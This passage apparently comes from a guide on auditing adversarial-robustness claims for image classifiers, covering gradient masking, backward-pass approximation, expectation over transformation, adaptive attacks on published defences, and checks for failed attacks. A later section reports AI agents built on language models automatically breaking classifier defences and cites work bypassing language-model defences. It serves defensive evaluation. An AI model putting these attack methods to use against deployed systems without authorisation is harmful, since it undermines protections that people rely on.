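Pooling adversarial examples is a better method, because anyone with the classifier can check them. The participants would send in their altered images, and the organiser would discard any that exceed the budget or fail to fool the classifier. It would then count an original image as broken if any laboratory broke it. If pooled robust accuracy is 52 per cent, the laboratory that reported 62 per cent missed adversarial examples for at least 10 per cent of the images. The pooled figure is still only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, but it is tighter than any participant can produce alone.

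No established proficiency test for adversarial robustness is publicly known. One may still exist, because organisers often advertise mainly to laboratories already in their field, so a buyer should ask the accreditation body. The public benchmarks are not substitutes, because the leaderboard ranks models and AttackBench ranks software, and neither tests whether a particular laboratory can use the software properly. Until a formal scheme is available, two or three laboratories could exchange models and altered images, and a buyer could ask to see the results.

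## Checking whether a good score is false

A score of 62 per cent from properly validated software can still be far too high, because an attack that works on the reference models may fail on the product. Gradient attacks can fail because of gradient masking, which makes a model's gradients useless for finding adversarial examples without removing those examples. Some developers build masking into a defence deliberately, and others cause it by accident.

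### A classifier that rounds its inputs

The three-value classifier from the previous section uses g = 2a − b + 0.5c. At (0.5, 0.9, 0.4), g is 0.3 and the classification is correct. A sign step with a budget of 0.1 moves the input to (0.4, 1.0, 0.3), where g is −0.05 and the class flips.

Suppose the developer adds a defence that rounds each value to the nearest 0.1 before scoring, in the hope of erasing small changes. Writing r for the rounding:

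g = 2r(a) − r(b) + 0.5r(c)

As with rounding in an 8-bit network, the gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at halfway points such as 0.45, where g jumps. FGSM multiplies the budget by the sign of the gradient, so when the gradient is zero it returns the original input. PGD started from the original input does the same, however many steps it takes. But rounding doesn't change (0.4, 1.0, 0.3), so that input still flips the class.

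*Obfuscated Gradients* gives a remedy called backward pass differentiable approximation. The attack runs the real rounding in the forward pass but replaces it in the backward pass with a similar function that has a useful derivative. Rounding moves a value by at most 0.05, so the identity function, r(x) = x, is similar enough. The attack then works as follows:

1. Round (0.5, 0.9, 0.4), which changes nothing, and compute g = 0.3.
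2. Treat the rounding as the identity and compute the gradient of the loss −g, which is (−2, 1, −0.5).
3. Move each value by 0.1 according to its sign, to (0.4, 1.0, 0.3).
4. Run the real classifier on the result, rounding included. It gives g = −0.05, a wrong answer.

PGD with steps of 0.02 also works. The first step gives (0.48, 0.92, 0.38), which rounds back to the original input, but the substitute gradient keeps the same direction. After three steps the input is (0.44, 0.96, 0.34), which rounds to (0.4, 1.0, 0.3). A change of 0.06 is therefore enough to fool the rounded classifier, while the unrounded one withstands any change up to about 0.085. So although the defence stops the standard attacks completely, it makes this input easier to attack.

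The real rounding has to stay in the forward pass. An analyst who removed it from both passes would compute g = 0.09 at (0.44, 0.96, 0.34) and wrongly conclude that the change had failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that replacing a component in both passes was much less effective against one published defence and completely ineffective against another.

### Other reasons an attack fails

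Thermometer encoding has the same fault as rounding. It turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, and higher values get more ones. Its developers combined it with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) and claimed 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. An attack that used a smooth substitute for the encoding in the backward pass reduced this to 30 per cent. An adversarially trained network without the encoding kept 47 per cent.

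Randomness can also make an attack fail. If a product randomly resizes each image, the gradient for one random draw may be useless for the next. Testers can deal with this by averaging the gradient over many draws at every step, a technique called expectation over transformation. One such defence had a reported accuracy of 32.8 per cent under its developers' strongest attack, and they dismissed an attack over more random patterns as computationally impossible. Averaging brought accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten draws. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) suggest fixing the random numbers as a test, because if the attack still fails, something other than randomness is stopping it.

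Some defences clean an image by running a network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input. The gradient through this loop is roughly a product with one factor for each pass. If each of 100 passes halves the gradient, it shrinks to about 10⁻³⁰ of its size, and if each pass increases it by half, it grows about 4 × 10¹⁷ times. The cleaned image usually resembles the original, so a tester can again replace the loop with the identity function in the backward pass. This reduced the accuracy of a defence called PixelDefend from a claimed 46 per cent to 9 per cent. A tester can also search only among images that the cleaning step leaves unchanged.

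When a classifier is extremely confident, its cross-entropy gradient can also round to zero, as the previous section explained. This is called saturation. Defensive distillation, a training method, causes it. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) reduced such a network's measured robust accuracy from 95 per cent to 1 per cent by making the attack use the class scores directly. Ordinary training can also cause saturation. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in classifiers for paper ballots and traced them to the limited precision of computer arithmetic. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a product without a special defence has usable gradients.

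The DLR loss avoids this kind of saturation, but it divides by a difference between class scores and can work poorly when those scores are nearly equal. One detector that Pintor and colleagues tested gave the classes nearly equal scores on unusual inputs. APGD left 20 per cent of that detector's answers correct with the DLR loss and 2 per cent with cross-entropy.

Finally, an attack can have good gradients but the wrong objective. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, examined a defence that gives every real class a dummy partner. If the network answers "dummy stop", the product reports "stop". An attack that only lowers the score for "stop" tends to push the image into "dummy stop", so the product still reports "stop". To succeed, an attack has to bring both scores below that of some other class. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the defence's robust accuracy was 58.61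 per cent under AutoAttack and 29.52 per cent under an attack with the right objective.

RoadSign 4.2 has a milder version of this problem. Under its claim, a withheld answer counts as wrong, so an attacker can succeed by pushing the highest score below the answer threshold. An attack designed only to raise a wrong class's score above the right one's may miss this easier route.

### The nine defences of 2018

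Evidence from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, made researchers take masking seriously. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine methods accepted there whose developers claimed, without proof, that they withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on zero or incorrect gradients, randomness, or gradients that vanished or exploded. The new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partly, each under the threat model its developers had chosen. The other two methods used adversarial training, and the attacks did not disprove their claimed robustness.

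The nine came from a single conference, so the proportion is weak evidence about products on sale today. But neither the developers' own white-box tests nor the expert reviewers who accepted the papers had caught the problem.

### The auditor's four checks

An auditor can recognise a faulty attack without knowing the true robust accuracy, because certain relations must hold between the results of sound attacks. If a relation doesn't hold, at least one of the attacks can be improved.

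**Black-box attacks should not beat white-box attacks.** A query-based attack uses less information than a gradient attack, so it should not break images that the gradient attack missed. If it does, the model is probably masking its gradients. The laboratory should compare results image by image, because two attacks can produce the same average accuracy but break different images. It should also try adversarial examples made on a similar model. The thermometer developers' own results showed this warning sign, as examples from another network reduced accuracy to 67 per cent, while their gradient attack left it at 80. If a single-step attack beats a many-step one, that is a related sign and suggests that the longer search is getting stuck. The comparison is less useful for products with randomness, because query-based attacks also do badly against them.

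**An unlimited budget must bring accuracy to zero.** With no limit on the change, an attacker can replace a picture of a stop sign with a picture of a yield sign, so any correct answers that remain are failures of the attack. Even an L-infinity budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same grey square, which forces the classifier to give them all the same answer. This test exposes the rounded classifier's false score, because FGSM returns the original input at every budget and accuracy never falls. Accuracy should also never rise as the budget grows. *Busting the Paper Ballot* describes an attack on one network whose results went both up and down as the budget increased.

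**More iterations must eventually stop improving the attack.** The convergence curves from the previous section provide this check. Pintor and colleagues re-examined a defence that its developers had tested with ten steps of PGD. With 100 steps, its measured robust accuracy fell from 48 per cent to zero. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, though one case needed a million. The check finds attacks that stopped too early but misses those that never moved, such as the attack on the rounded classifier, where every step has zero length and adding more changes nothing.

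**Random search must not find errors that the gradient attacks miss.** The laboratory tries at least 100,000 random changes within the budget. If any of them fools the classifier on an image where the gradient attacks failed, the laboratory needs to improve those attacks. For the rounded classifier with a budget of 0.1, about one in 64 random points rounds to (0.4, 1.0, 0.3), so a few hundred tries would almost certainly reveal the problem.

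Random search is much weaker on images. At 8/255, a gradient attack lowers the g of classifier A, from the section on writing the claim, by 3.86. If the attacker moves each of the image's 12,288 values up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects cancel out, and g typically changes by only about 0.035. Since g starts at 2, random search would never succeed on this easily fooled classifier. A success by random search is therefore strong evidence against the gradient attack, but a failure is hardly any evidence that the gradient attack works.

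*Keep It Real* (2025) used a more direct test on a defence that compresses images. It replaced the gradient with random noise and found that the attack worked about equally well, which suggests that the gradient had given the attack little useful information.

When a product fails any of these checks, the laboratory should repair the attack and run all four again before reporting a score.

### Six indicators of a failed attack

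Pintor and colleagues turned such checks into measurements that software can make while an attack runs. Each of their six indicators points to a probable fault and a way to fix it.

| Sign | Probable fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or the software cannot compute it | Part of the model has no usable gradient | Substitute another function in the backward pass |
| The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Randomness or a jagged loss | Average over random draws or nearby points |
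| The search ends in failure but succeeded at an earlier step | The program discards its own success | Return the best point found |
| The last ten iterations account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | The search stopped too early | Use more steps or longer ones |
| The altered image fools a stand-in model but not the product | The attack ignores part of the defence | Attack the complete product |
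| The attack fails with an unlimited budget | The search is stuck in a flat region | Change the loss |

The laboratory checks the first two signs on a small sample, such as ten images, because either fault can make a full attack pointless. It then runs the attack and checks the next three. If none of them appears and the attack still fails, it tries an unlimited budget.

Pintor and colleagues found the discarded-success fault in the PGD programs of the four most widely used Python attack libraries. AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, avoids this fault by recording the best altered image found at any point in the search.

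Pintor and colleagues tried the indicators on seven defences. At least one indicator appeared in every original evaluation, and the repairs reduced measured robust accuracy from 32–95 per cent to 0–9 per cent. No indicator appeared in either of two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network. The falls are too large to be explained by the small test sets of 100 images. However, researchers already knew that most of the original evaluations were wrong, so the experiment shows that the indicators detect known faults, not that they would find new ones.

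The results for six other published models are harder to interpret. Even with an unlimited budget, APGD failed on at least two of the ten images checked for each model, and Pintor and colleagues called all six evaluations unreliable. The indicator shows that the attack has a weakness, but it doesn't measure how much a better attack would lower the score at 8/255, and the drop might be very small.

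### Planting adversarial examples

A more demanding check is to give the attack something that is certainly there to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this by modifying the product's own network. For each test image, the laboratory follows these steps:

1. Choose random points well inside the allowed region around the image, and others on its edge.
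2. Keep every layer of the network except the last, and train a new last layer to put the inner points in one class and the edge points in another. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
3. Run the original attack on the modified network. The unaltered image is in the inner class, so every edge point is an adversarial example within the budget.
4. Run a random search with about as many tries as the attack makes.

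The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95 per cent of the images and clearly does better than random search. If random search does nearly as well, the test is too easy to show whether the attack is strong. The laboratory also scales the new layer so that its class scores have the same range as the original ones, because a different range could create or remove a saturation problem.

If a product has a detector, the attack must pass two versions of the test. In the regular version, it must find planted examples that the detector accepts, and in the inverted version, it must find ones that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector might pass the regular version if the detector rarely rejects anything, but it should then fail the inverted one.

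Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences whose original evaluations were all too weak, and it exposed 11 of them. Nine of the 11 had already fallen to better attacks. The other two fell during the study:

- One evaluation found planted examples for only 4 per cent of images. Its code let some of the network's internal settings change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues corrected this and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15 per cent to 1 per cent or less.
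- The other evaluation had ignored the product's detector. An attack that took account of it reduced robust accuracy from 99 per cent to below 12 per cent.

An auditor can also learn from the two evaluations that the test missed. In one, the attack program worked, but its users had set it to move away from the network's own answer instead of the correct one, so when the network was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The planted test cannot catch this error, because the modified network always classifies the unaltered image correctly. In the other evaluation, random search found more than 75 per cent of the planted examples, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

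Since all 13 evaluations were weak, the study gives little evidence of how often the test would reject a strong one. Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, even though they had broken their target defences. A failed test therefore shows that the attack could be stronger, but the product's score may not be badly wrong. The laboratory can also adjust the test's difficulty. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds, so the report should give the final settings and the random-search result.

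### Automated screening in 2025 and 2026

Some of these checks already run automatically. AutoAttack displays warnings about randomness and zero gradients, and RobustBench flags an entry when the Square attack gives a lower score than the gradient attacks.

AUTO-ART, the 2026 software described by Talluri, checks a model for gradient masking before the main attacks begin. It measures the average size of the gradient, the gap between white-box and black-box results, and the gradient's sensitivity to slight noise. It reports masking if at least two of the three exceed their thresholds. Talluri claims that it detected masking in 92 per cent of 12 configurations known to have it, which would be 11 of them.

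That figure deserves little weight. Talluri, an independent researcher, chose the gradient threshold to reach 92 per cent on those same 12 configurations, so they are not an independent test. The summary also defines the 92 per cent differently, as the share of flagged configurations that really had masking. More seriously, the first measure treats a large gradient as the warning sign, but the rounded classifier has a gradient of zero, with or without slight noise. The classifier would probably trigger only the black-box comparison, and AUTO-ART would then pass it. A laboratory could use such software to decide where to look first, but it should still run the four checks itself.

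### Why passing every check is not enough

A classifier with one input value can pass all four checks and still have an adversarial example. Suppose the input x starts at 0.5 and an attack can change it by at most 0.1. The classifier is right whenever x is below 0.7, except in an interval 0.00000002 wide at 0.43. The gradient points upwards, towards 0.7 and away from that interval.

A gradient attack moves x to 0.6 and fails, and more iterations don't move it any further. A query-based attack that follows the scores also stops at 0.6 and fails. With an unlimited budget, the attack passes 0.7 and succeeds, as a working attack should. The gap takes up one ten-millionth of the allowed range, so 100,000 random tries have about a 1 per cent chance of hitting it. None of the six indicators would appear, but someone who read the classifier's code would find the gap at once.

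A real network is unlikely to contain such a neat gap, but inputs with thousands of values leave far more room for regions that a search never visits. The checks mostly compare one attack with another, so they miss any fault that all the attacks share. A query-based attack with the wrong objective for the dummy-class defence would fail alongside the gradient attack, and their agreement would look like evidence that the good score was real. An attack that finds planted examples may still miss the product's own, which may be harder to find.

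Attacks can also fail for reasons these checks were not designed to detect. Talluri describes work on imbalanced gradients, where one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than another and pulls the search in a poor direction. The gradient is neither zero nor random, and the attack may still succeed on many images, but on fewer than it could.

Carlini and colleagues call their much longer checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect some completely ineffective defences would satisfy every item, and note that some of the strongest defences of the time failed some items. They advise the evaluator to ask why a particular defence might stop existing attacks, and then to build an attack that gets around that defence.

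## Attacking the particular model: how far scores fall

An attack suite runs the same attacks on every classifier. To make an adaptive attack, an analyst studies one product, works out why the usual attacks fail on it and writes an attack designed for that product. Adaptive attacks have left the scores of some published defences almost unchanged and reduced others to zero, depending mostly on how the defence works.

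### How an analyst builds an adaptive attack

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and recorded which attacks failed as well as which worked. Such papers usually show only the final, successful attack, so the record is useful to a laboratory that has to attack defences itself.

They began by reading the paper and the code, and often learned more from the code. One defence had extensive theory behind it, but it classified an image only by checking which of ten fixed points lay nearest to the network's output. An attack aimed directly at those points reduced accuracy from 24 per cent to below 0.5 per cent. They also found clues in the developers' own results. Another defence kept nearly 40 per cent accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, so the developers' attack had failed the unlimited-budget check.

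The next step was to find the part the robustness depended on. One classifier combined three networks, used random numbers throughout and scored each class by adding up four terms. Only one term differed much between classes, and a standard PGD attack on that term alone reduced accuracy to below 5 per cent.

Then the analyst writes a loss, and many developers' attacks go wrong at this step. One defence had a detector for each class and chose the class whose detector gave the highest score. Its developers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct class scores 5 and two wrong classes score 3 and 1. If the attack raises all three scores by 4, the loss rises from 3 to 7, but the correct class still wins with 9. Tramèr and colleagues want a loss to be consistent, meaning a higher value always corresponds to a stronger attack. Their replacement targeted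 each wrong class in turn and raised its score relative to the others until it won. It then raised the winning score further so that the defence would not reject the image. Accuracy fell from 55 to 37 per cent.

They kept their attacks as close to ordinary gradient descent as they could, because it is easier to see why a simple attack has failed, and added complications only when needed. To attack a group of networks trained to differ from one another, they mostly changed settings. The L-infinity budget was 0.01.

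| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Developers' evaluation, with 10 iterations | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 iterations | 20% |
| 250 iterations | 10% |
| Three runs for each image | 7% |
| A second attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original | 5% |
| Several runs of the second attack | 0% |

A laboratory that stopped at 20 per cent could have reported that figure in good faith.

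Attacking a detector requires a different approach. One of the thirteen defences added noise to each image and rejected it if the class scores moved in an unusual way. PGD tends to produce images about which the network is abnormally confident, while minimum-change attacks produce images abnormally close to the boundary between classes, and the detector could recognise both. The analysts instead altered the input until its class scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detection rate fell from the 71.4 per cent reported by the developers to 17 per cent, and to zero when the attack also averaged over the noise.

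The same procedure would work on RoadSign 4.2. If its smoothing filter averages neighbouring pixels, gradients pass through it and the attack can include the filter unchanged. A single loss that rewarded both wrong and withheld answers might push for conflicting changes to the image. It is simpler to run two attacks, one that raises the score of a wrong class and one that lowers the highest score, and to count the image as broken if either works.

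### The thirteen defences

The table gives the results from Tramèr and colleagues. Unless otherwise noted, the figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | How it works | Earlier result | After the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest values in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| The odds are odd | Rejects images whose class scores react unusually to noise | Detects 71.4% of attacks | Detects none |
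| Generative classifier | Scores each class partly by how well it can reconstruct the image | Standard attacks were ineffective | 0% |
| Sparse Fourier transform | Compresses the image first | Over 75% on handwritten digits with 55 pixels changed | A median of 14.8 changed pixels is enough, about the same as with no defence |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Trains the network to place each class near a fixed point | 24% under a standard attack | Below 0.5% |
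| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks that each answer a different yes/no question | 57% | Below 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ in their scores for wrong classes | 48.4% at 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 |
| EMPIR | Takes a vote among networks of different numerical precision | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |
| Temporal dependency, for speech | Checks that part of a recording gives the same words as the whole | The developers' attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the change | Always fooled, by changes only slightly larger than with no defence |
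| Mixup inference | Blends the image with others and averages the answers | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Uses one adversarially trained detector for each class | 55% | 37% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | Rejects images that react to noise or that a short attack cannot easily change | Developers' attacks succeeded 8.5% to 32% of the time in one test | 0%, with no attacks detected |

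Most of these developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no new defences came with such a test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But developers often reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own. The developers of twelve of the thirteen defences confirmed the new results, and the developers of the other did not reply.

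The new attacks used only techniques already in the literature. A laboratory can therefore work without inventing methods, but its analysts need to be able to tell which known method suits the product they are testing.

Three defences kept a substantial score: mixup inference, ME-Net and asymmetrical adversarial training. All three versions included adversarial training, and the added parts contributed little or did harm. The network behind mixup inference scored 42.5 per cent without the blending. ME-Net scored 32 per cent, while adversarial training alone scored over 40 per cent on the same type of network.

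AutoAttack is a standard suite, and its developers had tested it on four of the thirteen defences. On two of them it succeeded only partly, while the hand-made adaptive attacks succeeded completely. On k-winners-take-all, AutoAttack with its standard settings left 18.50 per cent of answers correct. The adaptive attack, which averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image at every step, left 0.16 per cent.

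### Defences that run an optimisation for each image

Some defences run extra computation on every input, either to clean the image or to adjust the network before classification. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* covers nine of them, again on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 for all except closed-loop control, where it is 2/255. The paper also gives the score of the underlying network without the defence.

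| Defence | Claimed | After the adaptive attack | Underlying network alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop control | 50% (34.5% when rebuilt) | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Hedge defence | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Single-step purification | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
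| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Reversal by natural supervision | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Adaptive denoising purification | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The last two columns explain much of the rest. Where the underlying network was already robust, the score fell by about 5 to 13 percentage points and ended at or below that network's own score. Where the network had little or no robustness, the defence lost more than half of its claimed score. Four of the nine defences made a robust network slightly weaker, and one of those four also took 407 times as long to answer.

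Before writing any attack, the laboratory can use this pattern by removing the added component and running its suite on the bare network. If the complete product scores 65 per cent and the bare network scores 8 per cent, nearly all of the claimed robustness comes from the component, so the laboratory should start there.

The anti-adversary defence shows how a component can raise a network's score without protecting it. The defence alters each image to make the network more confident in the answer it already gives. This almost never changes an answer, but it flattens the loss, which weakens attacks that depend on confidence. Under an attack that used only the final answers, the network scored 66.6 per cent with or without the defence. Adversarial examples made on the undefended network lowered both scores to 63.7 per cent.

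Two of the original evaluations contained an error that a laboratory could easily repeat. The developers ran AutoAttack on the underlying network and submitted the resulting images to the full defence. When AutoAttack fails on an image, it returns the unaltered original by default. The network was robust, so most of the supposed adversarial examples were unaltered images. For the stable neural ODE, this method gave a score of 60.9 per cent on 1,000 images. Submitting the most damaging altered version of every image instead, whether or not it had fooled the underlying network, lowered the score to 52.2 per cent.

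### Two later cases

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports a stronger adaptive attack that lowered the score of this 2024 defence, which combines information at several scales, and concludes that the defence isn't highly robust. The defence had looked convincing partly because its score under AutoAttack was high but not implausible. In addition, an attack that started from a blank image, with no limit on the change, and aimed for the class "cat" produced cat-like features, which suggested that the gradients were useful. ME-Net had also produced recognisable changes of this kind and had also failed, so such changes are weak evidence of robustness, even alongside a good AutoAttack result.

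The other case is the dummy-class defence, which gives each real class a partner and treats the two as the same answer. Yu and colleagues tested three versions, each built on a different form of adversarial training, on two image datasets with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Training method | Images | AutoAttack | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | CIFAR-10 | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| MART | CIFAR-10 | 50.18% | 39.83% |
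| Consistency-AT | CIFAR-10 | 57.18% | 31.32% |
| PGD-AT | CIFAR-100 | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| MART | CIFAR-100 | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| Consistency-AT | CIFAR-100 | 25.66% | 14.21% |

For the first row, a chart in the same paper gives 56.80 and 26.42 per cent instead, so the individual figures may be off by a few points. The gap is about 30 points either way. More computing time would not have closed the gap, because AutoAttack had the wrong objective. The tailored attack overtook it after three iterations, although AutoAttack used 4,900.

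### Plain adversarial training holds up better

Later attacks have usually lowered the score only a little when the developer trained an ordinary network on adversarial examples and added nothing else. The network trained with unlabelled images had a claimed robust accuracy of 62.5 per cent in 2019 and scored 59.53 per cent under AutoAttack in 2020. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* gives 59.2 per cent for it in 2022, on a sample of 1,000 images, and the small difference from the 2020 score could be chance. Both of the ICLR 2018 defences whose claims survived re-examination also used adversarial training.

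A plain network has no detector to evade, no filter to approximate and no random numbers to average over. This leaves the analyst little to adapt to, so the adaptive attack ends up being a well-tuned gradient attack with a good loss, which is roughly what AutoAttack already does. The small falls in score are therefore partly a sign that AutoAttack suits this kind of model.

The exception applies only to plain adversarial training. The k-winners-take-all and dummy-class defences also used adversarial training, but their scores fell sharply because of what their developers had added or changed.

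*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also describes adversarial training as robust in adaptive tests, but lists its limits: it scales poorly to larger models, reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs and does not carry over from one threat model to another.

### Which defences get re-examined

A buyer can't use these results to estimate how far an average product's score would fall. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences from papers accepted at three leading conferences, and where they expected several to fail in the same way, they included only one. They settled the list before attacking anything and reported every result, which removes one source of bias. But because they chose for variety, their list has a higher proportion of unusual mechanisms than the market does.

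Publication adds a further bias, because few journals would be interested in a paper whose best attack lowers a score from 59.5 to 59.2 per cent. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoAdvExBench*, a study of automated attacks, that researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a contribution. Attack papers therefore tend to present eight, nine, ten or thirteen broken defences together.

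Evaluators also need code that runs. The same study identified 211 varied papers on defences with public code, but only 46 could be reproduced after a few hours' work on each. Some weak defences have probably escaped attention because nobody could install them. Where code or trained models were missing, evaluators sometimes rebuilt the defence. The rebuilt closed-loop control scored 34.5 per cent under the original attack instead of the published 50, so its fall to 5.6 per cent may not exactly match how the developers' version would have performed.

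The tables are therefore strong evidence that a defence can lose most of its score even after its developers have tested it adaptively, but poor evidence of how often this happens. The type of defence is a better guide to how far a score will fall than an average across all the rows, which would mean very little.

### What automation changes

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks need a person to design them and that no automated tool could evaluate defences comprehensively. AI agents, which can read code, write programs and act on the results, have since weakened the first claim.

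The final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), tests whether agents built on language models can break image defences without human help. Some of the defences are exercises from a self-study course, whose writers rewrote published methods to make them easy to analyse. The rest are real defences, in researchers' original code or independent implementations. The strongest group of agents broke 87 per cent of the exercises but only 37 per cent of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79 and 30 per cent respectively, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75 and 13 per cent. A laboratory that chose an agent by its results on the exercises could easily choose one that is much weaker against real defences.

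According to an earlier version of the study, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues, each agent received the code, a working way to run the classifier, a budget and 1,000 images, and had to return altered images. An attack counted as successful if it left accuracy below half its original value. This is a low bar for an audit, since an attack that cut accuracy from 80 to 39 per cent would succeed even if a person could cut it to zero.

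That version also shows where agents got stuck. Its best agent on real code, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, worked through four stages on 51 implementations:

1. It got 31 of them to accept an image and return class probabilities in a usable form.
2. It obtained gradients for 22.
3. It made a single-step attack work on 13.
4. It made a many-step attack work on 11.

Much of the difficulty was ordinary software engineering. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not have. At the last stage, some agents failed to recognise gradient masking and continued to follow useless gradients.

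The best result on the benchmark's real defences rose from 21 per cent for one agent in the March 2025 version to 30 per cent for one agent and 37 per cent for the group in the final version. The models tested are now old, and no scores for newer ones are publicly known, so these figures probably understate what agents can do in late 2026.

Research on language models gives some idea of how human attackers compare with automated ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used stronger adaptive attacks to bypass defences, and notes that human experts often succeed where existing automated attacks fail. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents that repeatedly wrote and tested new attack programs within a fixed computing budget outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

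### What a laboratory can do

A laboratory should run its fixed suite of attacks before any adaptive ones. Further attacks can't raise measured robust accuracy, so a product that misses the pass mark under the suite will fail whatever the adaptive results. The client can then save the days of expert work for the next version.

If the product passes, the contract should guarantee a minimum of expert time, as the RoadSign claim does with 15 working days. To keep each trial short, analysts can develop an attack on 100 images, then run the finished version on the full sample. They should also have the developer's attack code and test results. Several of the thirteen evaluations contained clues that something was wrong, such as too few iterations or a large gap between two attacks that normally perform alike.

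The report should list the attempted attacks, including those that failed, and give the score after each day's work. If the scores at the end of four successive days are 62, 58, 57 and 57 per cent, the search has slowed, although a new idea could lower the score further. If they are 62, 55, 49 and 44 per cent, the score was still falling when the money ran out, and readers should not treat 44 per cent as a settled result.

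Analysts should also explain why they stopped. Tramèr and colleagues did this for asymmetrical adversarial training, whose score they had reduced to 37 per cent. Both the defence and their attack were simple, which reduced the chance of a mistake. Doubling the iterations and using ten restarts lowered the score by only about one more point. They still acknowledged that, without a proof, their result was empirical.

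A second team helps most if it doesn't see the first team's work. Suppose a classifier gets 920 of 1,000 unaltered images right. Team A breaks 300 of these and team B breaks 320, with 280 in common. Together they break 340, so the pooled score is 58 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for team A alone and 60 per cent for team B alone. The large overlap might mean that few vulnerable images remain, but it might equally mean that both teams had the same idea. The laboratory should therefore choose people with different backgrounds and compare their methods as well as their results.

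Agents are cheap to add. In the March 2025 study, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74. *Claudini* proposes making automated research of this kind the minimum for evaluating any defence. That is reasonable for a laboratory, provided that separate software checks the altered images and nobody treats an agent's failure as evidence that a defence works. The 2025 agents failed on most of the real defences, including some that people had already broken. The laboratory also has to check where the agent runs, because sending a client's code to an outside company's model could breach the confidentiality agreement.

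### Stating effort as attack potential

"Fifteen days" leaves out who did the work and what they had. The Common Criteria security scheme has a fuller way to describe effort. Evaluators rate an attack on five factors and add up the points. The total is the attack potential that someone needs to carry it out. Version 3.1 of the scheme's evaluation methodology uses these values:

| Factor | Lowest rating | Intermediate ratings | Highest rating |
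|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a week: 1; two weeks: 2; a month: 4; two months: 7; three months: 10; and so on | More than six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Proficient: 3; expert: 6 | Several kinds of expert: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3; sensitive: 7 | Critical: 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited: 0 | Easy: 1; moderate: 4 | Difficult: 10 |
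| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4; made to order: 7 | Several kinds made to order: 9 |

An attack that totals 0 to 9 points needs "basic" potential. The higher bands are "enhanced-basic" (10 to 13), "moderate" (14 to 19), "high" (20 to 24) and "beyond high" (25 or more). A product resists attackers of a given potential if every attack that works on it needs a higher potential.

Suppose an expert breaks RoadSign in 15 working days with a copy of the product and an ordinary graphics processor. The three weeks of work score 4, the expertise scores 6, and unlimited access and standard equipment score nothing. The fifth rating depends on how the weights are treated. If the developer guards them as critical information, they add 11 points, and the total of 21 makes the attack look "high". But the claim is about an attacker who already knows the weights, so they add nothing, and the total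 of 10 is only "enhanced-basic". Since the same work can produce either total, a report should give the five ratings separately and say how it treated the weights.

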